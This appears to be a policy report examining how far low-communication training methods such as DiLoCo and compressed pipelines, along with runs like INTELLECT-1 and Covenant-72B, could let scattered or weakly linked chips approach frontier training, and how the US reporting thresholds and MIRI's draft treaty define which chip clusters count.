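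Fifteen sites with 134 H100s each would have about as many GPUs as DeepSeek used. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) simulated the bandwidth needed between sites for a model of DeepSeek-V3's size in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. To spend half their time computing, the sites needed 324 gigabits per second with data parallelism, but only 1.7 with 300 inner steps between synchronisations. A small data centre could plausibly rent a connection of 1.7 gigabits per second, so for a model this large, memory limits who can take part far more than bandwidth does.

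### The cost of adding replicas

When replicas train separately, their weights diverge, and averaging them tends to produce a slightly worse model than keeping them in sync would. Charles and colleagues measured the difference by training models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion weights, with one, two, four and eight replicas. The replicas took 30 inner steps per round, and most models trained on about 20 tokens per weight. For each combination of model size and replica count, they searched for the best batch size and learning rates. They then used the trends to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion weights, which they trained with up to four replicas.

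The table gives the loss with data parallelism and the percentage by which DiLoCo's loss was higher or lower.

| Weights | Data parallelism | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not trained |
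| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not trained |

Using DiLoCo with a single replica saves no communication, but the occasional outer step seems to help training a little. Each doubling of the number of replicas generally makes training somewhat worse.

Loss falls very slowly as developers add compute, so even these small percentage increases can cancel the benefit of a lot of compute. Charles and colleagues fitted a formula to their results in which loss is proportional to N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116, where N is the number of weights and M the number of replicas. Going from one replica to eight raises the loss by 2.4 per cent. Offsetting that would take about 28 per cent more weights and 28 per cent more training tokens, or about 1.6 times the compute. Epoch AI puts the figure at 1.5 times, based on the same study.

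Epoch AI then extrapolates to 10,000 nodes and gets a sixfold loss, which corresponds to losing a factor of 1.5 each time the number of replicas grows eightfold. The researchers' own formula gives a nearly ninefold loss. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the data, which stop at eight replicas, and there are reasons to think the true loss could be smaller or larger.

The penalty shrank as the models grew, which is the main reason for optimism. By the same arithmetic, the penalty for going from one replica to eight was a factor of about 2.2 for the smallest model and only 1.3 at 2.4 billion weights. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team found that eight learners matched data parallelism on benchmarks for models with up to 9 billion weights, although benchmarks are a less sensitive measure than loss. DiLoCo also tolerates larger batches, so a developer who wants to use many chips at once loses less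 than the table suggests.

But with four replicas, the gap stopped shrinking and stayed at about 0.3 per cent at 2.4, 4 and 10 billion weights. Charles and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each number of replicas, and the curves implied that four replicas would overtake data parallelism at around 4 billion weights, but they hadn't done so at 10 billion. Imperfect settings may explain this, since the researchers didn't tune the two largest models individually. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the penalty disappears at frontier scale.

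The original DiLoCo paper is more worrying because using more than eight replicas barely improved the model. With the length of training per replica fixed, going from eight replicas to 64 meant processing eight times as much data, but perplexity improved only from 15.02 to 14.96. Sixteen replicas did better than 64, at 14.91. The model was very small and had probably seen more data than it could use, so this isn't a fair test of a frontier run. But it does show that extra replicas can add almost nothing, which a smooth formula fitted to eight or fewer replicas would not predict.

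Ten thousand replicas is also unrealistic for a very large model, because just holding 10,000 copies of DeepSeek-V3 would take 1.3 million H100s. Epoch AI's rule gives a loss of about 1.7-fold for the 15 sites in the example above and 2.5-fold for 100 sites. A later section considers whether to discount scattered chips by such a factor when counting them.

### Chips too small to hold a replica

DiLoCo, like plain data parallelism, needs enough memory at each site for a full replica of the model. At 16 bytes per weight, a single L40S can hold about 3 billion weights and a server with eight H100s about 40 billion. If the model is too large for one site, a developer can use pipeline parallelism to split each replica across several sites, each holding some of the layers.

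As with tensor parallelism, this gets easier as models get wider, because arithmetic grows faster than traffic. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for unreliable machines that builds on this. Nodes form temporary pipelines at random and rearrange themselves when one drops out. The researchers trained a model with a billion weights on T4s, which are small, old NVIDIA data-centre cards, over connections slower than 200 Mbps. The model reused its weights in several layers, and would have had about 13 billion without this sharing.

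A wider model alone isn't enough at internet speeds, so developers also have to compress the activations. This is harder than compressing weight updates, because errors build up as the activations pass through layer after layer. Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Subspace Networks*, avoid the errors by changing the model. (Their method is also known as Protocol Models.)

In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer adds its output to a running total that it passes on. Ramasinghe and colleagues restrict the weights that produce these outputs so that the outputs lie in a small subspace. A site can then send the running total as a few numbers per token instead of thousands. Only each token's initial representation falls outside the subspace, and every site can look that up in its own copy of a table. The next site can therefore recover the running total exactly.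 The same method compresses the gradients sent back. The subspace shifts slowly during training to follow what the model is learning.

Researchers report up to 100-fold compression with no harm to training. In their largest test, they split a model with 8 billion weights across four regions connected over the internet, and it learned as well as one trained over data-centre links.

Suppose that each layer of the largest Llama 3 model sits on its own L40S, in its own building, with a 60 Mbps connection. A card in the middle of the pipeline has to upload about 65,500 bytes per token, in activations sent forward and gradients sent back. Its connection could carry about 114 tokens per second, while the card could process about 7,500, so the card would sit idle 98 per cent of the time. With 100-fold compression, the connection could carry about 11,400 tokens per second, so the card would no longer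 have to wait.

So compression could in principle make up for the lack of fast links, but memory is one of two other obstacles. One layer of that model needs about 51 GB at 16 bytes per weight, slightly more than an L40S has, so the owner would have to move some of the optimizer state to the host's memory.

The more serious one is the length of the pipeline. A single pipeline of 126 cards would take over 60 years to process as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. Finishing in one year would take 63 pipelines, or about 7,900 cards, if no card ever sat idle. But if the 63 pipelines share a batch of 16 million tokens, each gets only about 31 sequences of 8,192 tokens. Under the simple schedule described earlier, with one sequence per microbatch, the cards would sit idle 80 per cent of the time and the run would take about five years. Larger batches or better schedules would help. *Unextractable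 Protocol Models* (2026) mentions newer work that makes training asynchronous to hide the communication time, which might also reduce the idle time.

The same paper describes decentralized pipeline training as "now well established", which is generous. Epoch AI lists the 8-billion-weight model and a 7.5-billion-weight model trained by a network of volunteers, but both are about a fiftieth of the size of the largest Llama 3 model. Researchers are also still working on the compression itself. For example, *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) proposes its own changes to the transformer so that the stages can send less data.

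Sources also disagree somewhat about whether the compression reduces performance. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) refers to a performance loss in replicas that compress their activations, and finds that mixing in replicas that don't compress can reduce this loss. In that scheme, a site with fast links trains normally, a site with poor internal links runs a compressed pipeline, and the two exchange updates using SparseLoCo. A cluster with poor internal links could therefore contribute to a training run without having to do all of it.

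### Fast links inside the replica

DiLoCo does not reduce the traffic inside a replica. Douillard and colleagues noted in 2023 that each replica still needs its devices in one place, though fewer of them. Each learner in Decoupled DiLoCo is a smaller version of an ordinary data-parallel job. If the model is too big for one chip, the chips at a site still exchange data at every step, no matter how rarely the site contacts other sites.

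DiLoCo therefore mainly weakens the case for excluding chips for being in small nodes or clusters. Seventeen eight-GPU H100 servers in one modest room could hold a replica of DeepSeek-V3 and connect to similar rooms elsewhere over a commercial internet connection. A group of 224 L40S cards could also hold a replica, but they would face the same problems inside it as in a single large cluster, and DiLoCo wouldn't make their links faster.

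A single server with eight H100s is too small to hold a replica of a frontier model, but its NVLink lets it work as a fast pipeline stage. Sixteen such servers could hold the largest Llama 3 model, with about eight layers each. To keep up with its GPUs, a server in the middle of the pipeline would have to upload about 11 Gbps without compression, or about 110 Mbps if 100-fold compression worked at that model size. A 16-server pipeline would also leave its GPUs idle for less time than a chain of 126 single cards. So if compressed pipelines scale up, small servers with fast links would probably benefit before cards without them.

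## How near to the frontier has training over slow connections come?

As of March 2026, the largest model known to have been trained from scratch over ordinary internet connections had 72 billion weights. Training it took about a thousandth of the computation used to train Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025. Every participant had at least one server with eight fast GPUs, so the developers did not rely on weakly linked chips.

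### Three runs

Prime Intellect, a start-up that pools chips from many owners, trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, 2024). Thirty contributors on three continents lent servers with eight H100s each, and up to 14 servers ran at once. Using DiLoCo, the servers trained for about 38 minutes in each round, then exchanged updates for one to seven minutes over connections of 500 Mbps to 4 Gbps.

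The servers spent 96 per cent of their time computing when all of them were in the United States, and 83 per cent when they were spread across continents. The GPUs reached 36 to 41 per cent of their rated speed. That is close to what Meta achieved for Llama 3 in a single cluster, but a model with 10 billion weights is much easier to run efficiently.

Fast internet connections between servers sometimes slowed for no apparent reason, so the software kept measuring the connections and changing the order in which servers passed data around. When a new server joined, the others waited 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the model.

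The same method would have worked poorly with a much larger model. Averaging 72 billion weights in 8-bit numbers among 14 servers would take about 36 minutes at 500 Mbps, nearly as long as the training between exchanges. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model of that size with SparseLoCo, which let each participant send only 1.6 per cent of the values after every 30 steps. They trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, this took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, eight times as many as INTELLECT-1.

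Anyone with at least eight B200s, NVIDIA GPUs newer than the H100, could join the Covenant run. A blockchain network rewarded participants, and a program checked the updates they submitted, partly by testing whether they improved the model's predictions. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with an average of 17 in each round.

Lidin and colleagues report that each round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so the GPUs computed for 94.5 per cent of the time. They say they assumed limits of 500 Mbps for downloads and 110 Mbps for uploads, but at those speeds communication would take much longer than 70 seconds. Each update is about 2 GB, which takes 143 seconds to upload at 110 Mbps, and downloading updates from 19 other participants would take another ten minutes. Either the connections were faster than stated, or participants moved some of the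 data while they were computing. The times would roughly fit if the limits were in megabytes per second, not megabits. At the stated speeds, and if participants moved no data while computing, the GPUs would have computed for only 62 per cent of the time.

Google ran its test on private connections between its own data centres. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard (2026) reports training a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions linked at 2 to 5 Gbps. Eight groups of TPUs trained about as fast as they would have in one data centre, and more than 20 times as fast as with ordinary data parallelism over the same connections. Douillard acknowledges that the comparison with ordinary data parallelism is somewhat contrived, because anyone planning to use it on a large scale would have arranged for more bandwidth.

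| Run | Weights | Training operations | Each participant's hardware | Connection | Time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | 8 H100s | 0.5 to 4 Gbps | 83–96% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 8 or more B200s | 0.5 Gbps down, 0.11 up (as stated) | 94.5% (as stated) |
| Google's test | 12 billion | Not given | A group of TPUs | 2 to 5 Gbps | About the same as in one data centre |

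At 20 tokens per weight, a common ratio, training Google's 12-billion-weight model would have taken about 1.7 × 10^22 operations, less than a third of INTELLECT-1's total. Google used other models, with up to 9 billion weights, to compare the quality of its method with that of ordinary training. The 12-billion-weight test is therefore good evidence about speed over long distances, but provides little evidence about quality or scale.

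### How good the models were

Lidin and colleagues tested their model against five others on seven standard benchmarks. The table gives the average score and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25 per cent. The operation counts are estimates based on the number of weights in each model and the number of tokens it was trained on.

| Model | Trained over | Training operations | Average of seven | MMLU |
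|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 6 × 10^22 | 57.7 | 32.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | One cluster | 8.4 × 10^22 | 61.3 | 41.7 |
| Consilience 40B | Internet | 2.9 × 10^23 | 49.0 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10^23 | 69.6 | 67.1 |
| K2 65B | One cluster | 5.5 × 10^23 | 69.3 | 65.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | One cluster | 8.4 × 10^23 | 71.3 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B did about as well as K2, a model of similar size that took slightly more computation to train. This is encouraging, but training over the internet could still have moderately reduced Covenant-72B's quality. The two models learned from different data, and Covenant-72B finished its training on higher-quality text that included instructions, mathematics and code. The comparison with Llama 2 is also imperfect because that model dates from 2023, when developers used computation less efficiently. A fair test would require training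 the same model on the same data in one cluster, which would take as much computation as the original run.

The size of these training runs alone doesn't show how good the resulting models are. Consilience, a model from Nous Research, took nearly five times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on all seven benchmarks.

### Fast links in every node

All three runs used chips with fast chip-to-chip links. Jaghouar and colleagues split the INTELLECT-1 model across the eight H100s in each server, which exchanged data over NVLink. NVIDIA's eight-GPU B200 servers also use NVLink, and Google's TPUs use ICI. The runs are therefore evidence against excluding fast chips just because they sit in small or scattered clusters, but they are not direct evidence about chips without fast links.

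L40S cards might have been able to do the same work. At 16 bytes per weight, Covenant-72B takes up 1,152 GB, which would fill 24 cards with no room left for activations. If each participant had 40 cards in five servers and used fully sharded data parallelism, the cards would need about 29 seconds to compute one of Covenant's training steps at 40 per cent of their rated speed. Each card would also need to receive about 420 GB of weights and gradients per step, which takes 13 seconds over PCIe 4.0.

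The cards would then spend about 70 per cent of their time computing, even without overlapping computation with data transfer, if the network between the servers kept up. This estimate is rough and fairly generous, because a developer short of memory might have to process the batch in smaller pieces and transfer the weights more often. Still, it suggests that weak links alone would not have prevented a run of this size. The best evidence from real runs on weakly linked hardware still comes from the much smaller models trained with compressed pipelines.

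### The distance to the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, about 1,000 times less than the largest frontier runs. Training runs over the internet had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had recently grown fivefold a year. If both rates continued, training over the internet would catch up in about five and a half years.

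Covenant-72B falls within Epoch AI's range, so it did not narrow the gap. It used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and came out about fifteen months later. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, no faster than the frontier. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but the twentyfold annual rate is not very reliable either, because it starts from tiny projects. Epoch AI's total growth of 600,000-fold implies a starting point of at most about 10^18 operations, which one H100 could perform in less than an hour.

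Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* implies a figure of about 5 × 10^26 operations for Grok 4. Ten more months of fivefold annual growth would put the frontier at about 2 × 10^27 in October 2026, some 4,000 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. To keep up its twentyfold rate, internet training would have needed a completed run of about 7 × 10^24 operations by then, fifteen times Covenant-72B's compute. These are projections, and any larger internet run since March 2026 would narrow the gap.

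The gap in speed may be wider than Epoch AI thought. Epoch estimated the speed of Templar, the network behind Covenant-72B, at 9 × 10^17 operations per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. Lidin and colleagues' figures for the Covenant-72B run imply a much lower speed, roughly 7 × 10^16 operations per second, with an average of 17 participants processing about 200 million tokens per round. About 170 H100s in a single cluster could match that at 40 per cent of their rated speed. At Covenant-72B's pace, training Grok 4 would take more than 230 years.

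### Bandwidth or chips?

Epoch AI nevertheless considers bandwidth the smaller obstacle, because developers can reduce traffic in several ways that INTELLECT-1 didn't use. Sending 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, and only a quarter of the values, would cut each message to an eighth of its size, so the same connections could support a model eight times as large. A larger model also needs proportionally more training text, so the run could use 64 times the computation. Exchanging data while the chips keep computing would allow the model to double in size again, which would raise the computation another fourfold.

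Together, these steps would allow a run 256 times the size of INTELLECT-1, or about 1.5 × 10^25 operations. That is a thirtieth of Grok 4's total, so a frontier run would also need heavier compression, longer rounds or faster connections. None of these seems out of reach. Covenant-72B's updates were already compressed 146-fold, compared with fourfold for INTELLECT-1, and Douillard describes 2 to 5 Gbps as relatively achievable over existing connections between data centres.

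But the method of compressing the updates matters. In Google's tests on a 2-billion-weight model, cutting each value from 16 bits to 4 barely affected the loss, but cutting it to 2 bits raised the loss by 32 per cent. Covenant's participants could send 2-bit values because SparseLoCo uses error feedback.

Gathering the chips looks harder. Epoch AI compares training over the internet with two other projects that pooled computers. Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second. A network of that speed could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, roughly as many as were used to train Llama 3 or GPT-4. The Bitcoin network contains about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI hardware would buy about a gigawatt of capacity, enough for a training run of 3 × 10^27 operations.

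Neither Folding@home nor Bitcoin is a close comparison for training over slow connections. Folding@home's volunteers could work on separate simulations without holding a copy of a huge model or exchanging updates. Bitcoin shows how much equipment people will buy when a network pays them, but its specialised machines can't train AI. Epoch AI concludes that today's training networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold but are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

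This forecast is mainly about start-ups and volunteers. A government or large company that already owned enough chips would not have to recruit anyone, but it would still need a huge number. Matching Grok 4's training in 100 days would take about 145,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed. Spreading the run over 100 sites would raise the total to about 360,000, because Epoch AI's rule gives a 2.5-fold loss for that many replicas. Each site would then need about 3,600 H100s, which is still a sizeable data centre.

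### Large sites joined by fibre

Companies can also train across several sites without using the internet. Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 data centres in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity. Together, the sites would hold about 3.7 million GPUs in NVL72 racks. They would perform 5 × 10^28 operations in about 100 days, a hundred times as many as were used to train Grok 4.

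The design uses ordinary data parallelism to train a model with 72 trillion weights, 4 trillion of them active for each token, in batches of 1.1 billion tokens. Each step would take about five seconds. The sites would have to exchange their gradients in a quarter of a second to add no more than 5 per cent to the training time.

Distance is a minor problem, because light takes 24 milliseconds to travel through the 4,800 km of fibre. Bandwidth is a bigger one, because each pair of neighbouring sites would need a connection of 6 million Gbps, more than a million times as fast as those in Google's test. But Epoch AI estimates that the fibre and switches would cost $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

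Companies have already split training between buildings on a smaller scale. According to Epoch AI, Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and NVIDIA tested training a 340-billion-weight model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses while they can get enough power, because separate sites need more permits and more complicated software, and have more points of failure.

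This kind of decentralized training has little effect on which chips a count should leave out. The smallest of the design's 23 sites would have about 1,500 racks, or 110,000 GPUs, so a count that excluded small clusters and weakly linked chips would still include every site.

Home computers are at the other extreme. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a study of devices that could verify how people use AI chips, argue that regulators can focus on data centres. They write that training very powerful models across large numbers of home computers is "unlikely to ever be feasible". They mean powerful relative to the best models of the time, so a home-trained model that matched an old frontier model would not disprove their claim.

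None of the three runs used home computers, so none counts against Aarne and Petrie's claim. But "ever" is a strong word, and they give no calculation to support it. Epoch AI reaches a similar practical conclusion for this decade, but thinks frontier training over the internet is probably technically feasible. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge significant uncertainty about training across data centres, which matters more for deciding whether to count small clusters.

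### Reinforcement learning

Weakly linked chips can contribute more easily through reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. The machines that write the answers need a copy of the current weights but don't have to exchange gradients. They send back mostly text, at a few bytes per token, whereas an L40S in the middle of the Llama 3 pipeline described earlier would have to upload 65,500 bytes per token.

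*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) used this division of labour to train a 32-billion-weight model. Trusted machines in one place updated the weights, while outside contributors generated answers. Relay servers distributed each new version of the weights, which is about 64 GB and would take 17 minutes to download at 500 Mbps. Contributors didn't have to wait for it, because the system accepted answers from slightly older versions.

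According to Epoch AI, the network that generated answers used about 80 per cent of the total computation, four times as much as the machines that updated the model. The share was high partly because the developers discarded groups of answers that gave the model nothing to learn from, such as groups in which every answer earned the same score. Other developers might need fewer answers for each update.

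Jaghouar and colleagues say that consumer GPUs can generate the answers, but one gaming card would not be enough for this model. The weights alone would fill nearly three RTX 4090s, which have 24 GB of memory each. Contributors couldn't compress the weights to fit, because the checking software detects answers from compressed models. Two L40S cards could hold the weights, with 32 GB to spare.

Prime Intellect's next model, *INTELLECT-3* (2025), has 106 billion weights, of which 12 billion are active for each token. The company trained it on up to 512 H200s in a single cluster. It scored higher than Z.ai's finished version of the same base model on every benchmark the developers reported. Epoch AI expects the run to help make larger decentralized runs possible. Prime Intellect specialises in decentralized training, so its use of one cluster for its larger model is mild evidence that a single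 cluster is still more convenient.

Larger models are harder to run on weakly linked chips because the active weights have to be read from memory for every token generated. The largest Llama 3 model has 810 GB of weights and would need at least 17 L40S cards. If each card held a run of layers, each token would pass through the cards one after another. NVIDIA rates the L40S's memory at 864 GB/s, so generating a token would take almost a second. An answer of 30,000 tokens, which is plausible for a model that reasons at length, would take nearly eight hours.

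The cards could work on many answers at once, but that wouldn't finish any of them sooner. By the time an answer was ready, the trainers might have updated the weights many times. Jaghouar and colleagues note that systems like theirs typically discard answers from outdated weights, and their relay servers keep only the latest five versions of the weights.

Splitting every layer across the 17 cards would let them read their weights at the same time, cutting the reading time to about 55 milliseconds per token. But the cards would have to combine their results twice in each of the 126 layers, or 252 times per token. With a delay of 30 milliseconds per exchange, typical of a long internet connection, the exchanges alone would take more than seven seconds per token. To generate quickly, a model of this kind therefore needs chips that are close together and well connected, though ordinary data-centre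 networking may be enough. Zhao and colleagues put the theoretical limit for DeepSeek-V3 over a 400-gigabit network at 67 tokens per second. At that speed, the same answer would take under eight minutes.

Mixture-of-experts models are easier to run on slow cards because each token uses only some of the weights. INTELLECT-3's weights (212 GB) would fit on five L40S cards, and generating a single answer requires reading only about 24 GB of them per token. Even working one after another, the cards could generate up to 36 tokens per second. An ordinary server with eight L40S cards could therefore contribute answers for a model of that size.

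Epoch AI expects much of the computation in future large training runs to go to reinforcement learning and generating training data instead of pre-training on text. If so, weakly linked chips could do a growing share of the work, but the training would still have to start from a capable model. INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B and INTELLECT-3 from GLM-4.5 Air, which other companies had trained.

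## How do cluster rules decide which sets of chips are too small to matter?

Regulators can't watch every server, so a cluster rule needs a size below which they ignore a group of chips. It also needs a test for when several machines count as one group. Unlike the export thresholds described earlier, which applied to a single chip wherever it was, cluster rules depend on how many chips an owner has brought together and how well they are connected.

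### The American reporting thresholds

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to make owners of large computing clusters report their location and total computing power. The order included a definition to use until the department wrote its own. According to the text in the Federal Register (2023), a cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, were joined by networking of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbps), and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

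At 16-bit precision, 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s. But the order didn't specify the precision or whether to count sparsity. An H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, and sparsity doubles the rating again, so on the broadest reading about 25,000 H100s would have been enough. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which is too few on any reading.

The order also required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A cluster at the size limit could do that much training in 12 days at full speed, or in about a month at 40 per cent of full speed. A cluster a tenth as large could do it in under ten months at the same 40 per cent, and its owner wouldn't have had to report the cluster. The developer would still have had to report the model, but the government would have had no record of the hardware to check against the developer's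 account.

The single-data-centre condition left another gap. On the earlier estimate, matching Grok 4's training with 100 sites would take about 3,600 H100s at each, and none of those sites would have been reportable. The order's provisional rules for foreign customers of American cloud companies used the same definition of a cluster, so a cloud company had to report a foreign customer's training run only if the run exceeded 10^26 operations and took place on such a cluster.

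In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. The proposal in the Federal Register (2024) kept the threshold of 10^20 operations per second but excluded sparsity, which narrowed what the threshold could be read as to between about 50,000 and 101,000 H100s. It also dropped the condition that the chips be in a single data centre and raised the network speed threshold to over 300 Gbps.

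Under the 2023 order's location condition, the owner of the 23 data centres in Epoch AI's design would have reported 23 separate clusters. Without that condition, the sites would have counted as one cluster because very fast fibre joins them. The four regions in Google's DiLoCo test exchanged data at only 2 to 5 Gbps, so sites connected like that would have counted separately even without the condition, however well they trained together.

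The bureau didn't explain why it tripled the network speed. The 400-gigabit adapters common in H100 clusters would pass the new test, while the single 200-gigabit adapter in each Fire-Flyer 2 server would not. A network of exactly 300 Gbps per chip is still fast enough for training. In the earlier example with 128 replicas of the largest Llama 3 model, exchanging gradients at that speed would take a third of a second for every 5.9 seconds of computing. Neither text makes clear whether the speed applies to each chip, each machine or each cable. The difference matters because a server with eight 200-gigabit adapters has 1,600 Gbps in total.

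These thresholds suited the bureau's narrow purpose, which was to learn what the largest developers could offer the defence industry and how safe their models were. The bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies would exceed the thresholds. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Neither text had a requirement for the links between chips inside a machine, so about 276,000 L40S cards on a fast enough network would have counted just as 101,000 H100s did.

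### Sixteen H100s

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if developers build it with current methods, has drafted a treaty with a size limit about 6,300 times lower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Owners would have to keep every "covered chip cluster" in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor.

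A covered chip cluster has more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, or more than 1,280 GB of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the bandwidth between their servers adds up to more than 25 Gbps, or if their owners have networked them to work together.

| | 2023 order | 2024 proposal | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity (operations per second) | 10^20 | Over 10^20 | Over 1.6 × 10^16 |
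| The same in H100s, at 16 bits | About 101,000 | About 101,000 | 16 |
| Memory | No test | No test | Over 1,280 GB |
| What makes machines one cluster | One data centre and over 100 Gbps | Over 300 Gbps | Same place, over 25 Gbps in total, or shared work |
| Training threshold in the same rule | 10^26, to report | 10^26, to report | 10^24, banned |
| Time for a cluster at the limit to reach it, at full 16-bit speed | 12 days | 12 days | 2 years |

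The last row explains most of the difference in size. Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly because such a cluster, using 8-bit arithmetic at half its rated speed, would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. The owner of an exempt cluster could therefore do a run that needs approval fairly easily, but would need two years or more to finish a banned one.

Cost and ease of detection also influenced the number. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. A lower limit would therefore be hard to enforce. They say the limit might still have to fall to eight H100-equivalents, and they describe all their thresholds as guesses.

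A limit fixed in H100-equivalents allows fewer chips with each generation. Four Rubin GPUs, the number in NVIDIA's NVL4 unit, already equal about 16 H100s.

### What joins chips into a cluster

Under the location test, three eight-GPU H100 servers in the same building are a covered cluster even if no cable connects them. Scher and colleagues don't defend this test separately, but it is sensible because an owner can connect neighbouring servers much faster than inspectors can return to check the wiring. It also covers second-hand servers that an owner buys gradually and installs side by side.

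The test could inconvenience people who don't intend to train a large model. The definition doesn't mention ownership, so three university departments with one server each in a shared building might together have a covered cluster. The draft would let large data centres stay where they are, but owners of smaller groups of chips might have to move them into one and use them remotely.

The bandwidth test adds up all the connections between separate servers. Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 25 Gbps because that is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so ordinary people wouldn't form a cluster by accident. Inside a data centre, that threshold is very low, a sixteenth of the speed of one 400-gigabit adapter.

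The bandwidth threshold is high for low-communication training. In simulations by Charles and colleagues, sites training a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 needed only 1.7 Gbps to spend half their time computing. The bandwidth test alone could therefore miss sites that were training together quite efficiently.

The test of shared work covers chips in distant servers because it has no minimum connection speed. Each of INTELLECT-1's servers had half the computing capacity the draft allows, but up to 14 ran at once, and together they would have been a covered cluster of 112 H100s. The shared-work test is also the hardest to apply. Inspectors can count the chips in a building and measure the speed of a cable, but they have to learn what distant chips are doing to establish that they share a job.

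Besides the cluster tests, the draft would require monitoring of newly made AI chips from the factory until they are in a declared cluster, and reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. Most chips left in small unmonitored groups would probably be ones that owners had bought before the agreement.

None of the tests depends on whether a chip has fast links. The draft even counts hardware that wasn't designed for AI if an owner could effectively repurpose it. Since an RTX 4090 has a TPP above 4,800, 53 of these gaming cards in one building would be enough to exceed the limit. Shavit, by contrast, excluded such cards no matter how many an owner had.

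### Why memory counts as well as speed

Scher and colleagues consider memory less important than arithmetic speed overall. The only reason they give for limiting memory is to prevent illicit distributed training. They don't spell out the argument, but it follows from how low-communication training works.

Under DiLoCo, each site has to hold a full copy of the model, and 1,280 GB can hold a model with 80 billion weights, not counting activations. If the rule limited only arithmetic speed, a site could use slower chips with plenty of memory to hold a considerably larger model and still stay under the limit.

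The limit on computing capacity alone would allow an owner 43 L40S cards, which hold 2,064 GB, enough for about 129 billion weights. The memory limit allows only 26 cards, enough for 78 billion. So relative to computing capacity, the draft is stricter about the L40S than about the H100, even though the L40S has much worse links.

The rules also treat some clusters with the same arithmetic speed differently because of their memory. Two eight-GPU H100 servers are exactly at both limits and are exempt. Two eight-GPU H200 servers have 2,256 GB of memory, so they are covered.

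Better communication methods would weaken a limit on memory less than one on network speed. Compressed pipelines could still weaken a memory limit, because each site would hold only some of the model's layers. However, Ramasinghe and colleagues' largest test of that approach used a model with 8 billion weights. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) finds in a simulation that small sites could together exceed training thresholds at extra cost, and recommends registering clusters by memory as well as speed.

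The draft isn't entirely consistent about this. Its article on consolidating chips restates the limit as 16 H100-equivalents and leaves out memory. If negotiators kept that wording, an owner with a lot of memory but little computing power could argue that the duty to declare didn't apply.

### Hardware that keeps a group small

An exempt group of chips can grow whenever its owner buys another server. Some proposals would prevent this by restricting how fast the chips can communicate outside their group, an idea that Shavit raised in a footnote.

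*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal from RAND, an American research organisation, called a "fixed set". Each chip could communicate at high speed only with an approved list of other chips in its pod, and slowly with everything else. Another proposal, from a request for comment by the Bureau of Industry and Security, would limit communication outside the pod to less than 1 GB/s.

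Chips in a fixed set keep their fast links to their neighbours but can't join a larger cluster at full speed. A rule that exempted fixed sets would not justify exempting the L40S, because owners can still connect any number of those chips over Ethernet, even without fast links.

Nobody has built such a restriction into a chip. Ansari considers the idea speculative, although limits imposed by equipment outside the chip could come sooner. He also finds no published analysis of what bandwidth would prevent frontier training but still allow other legitimate supercomputing.

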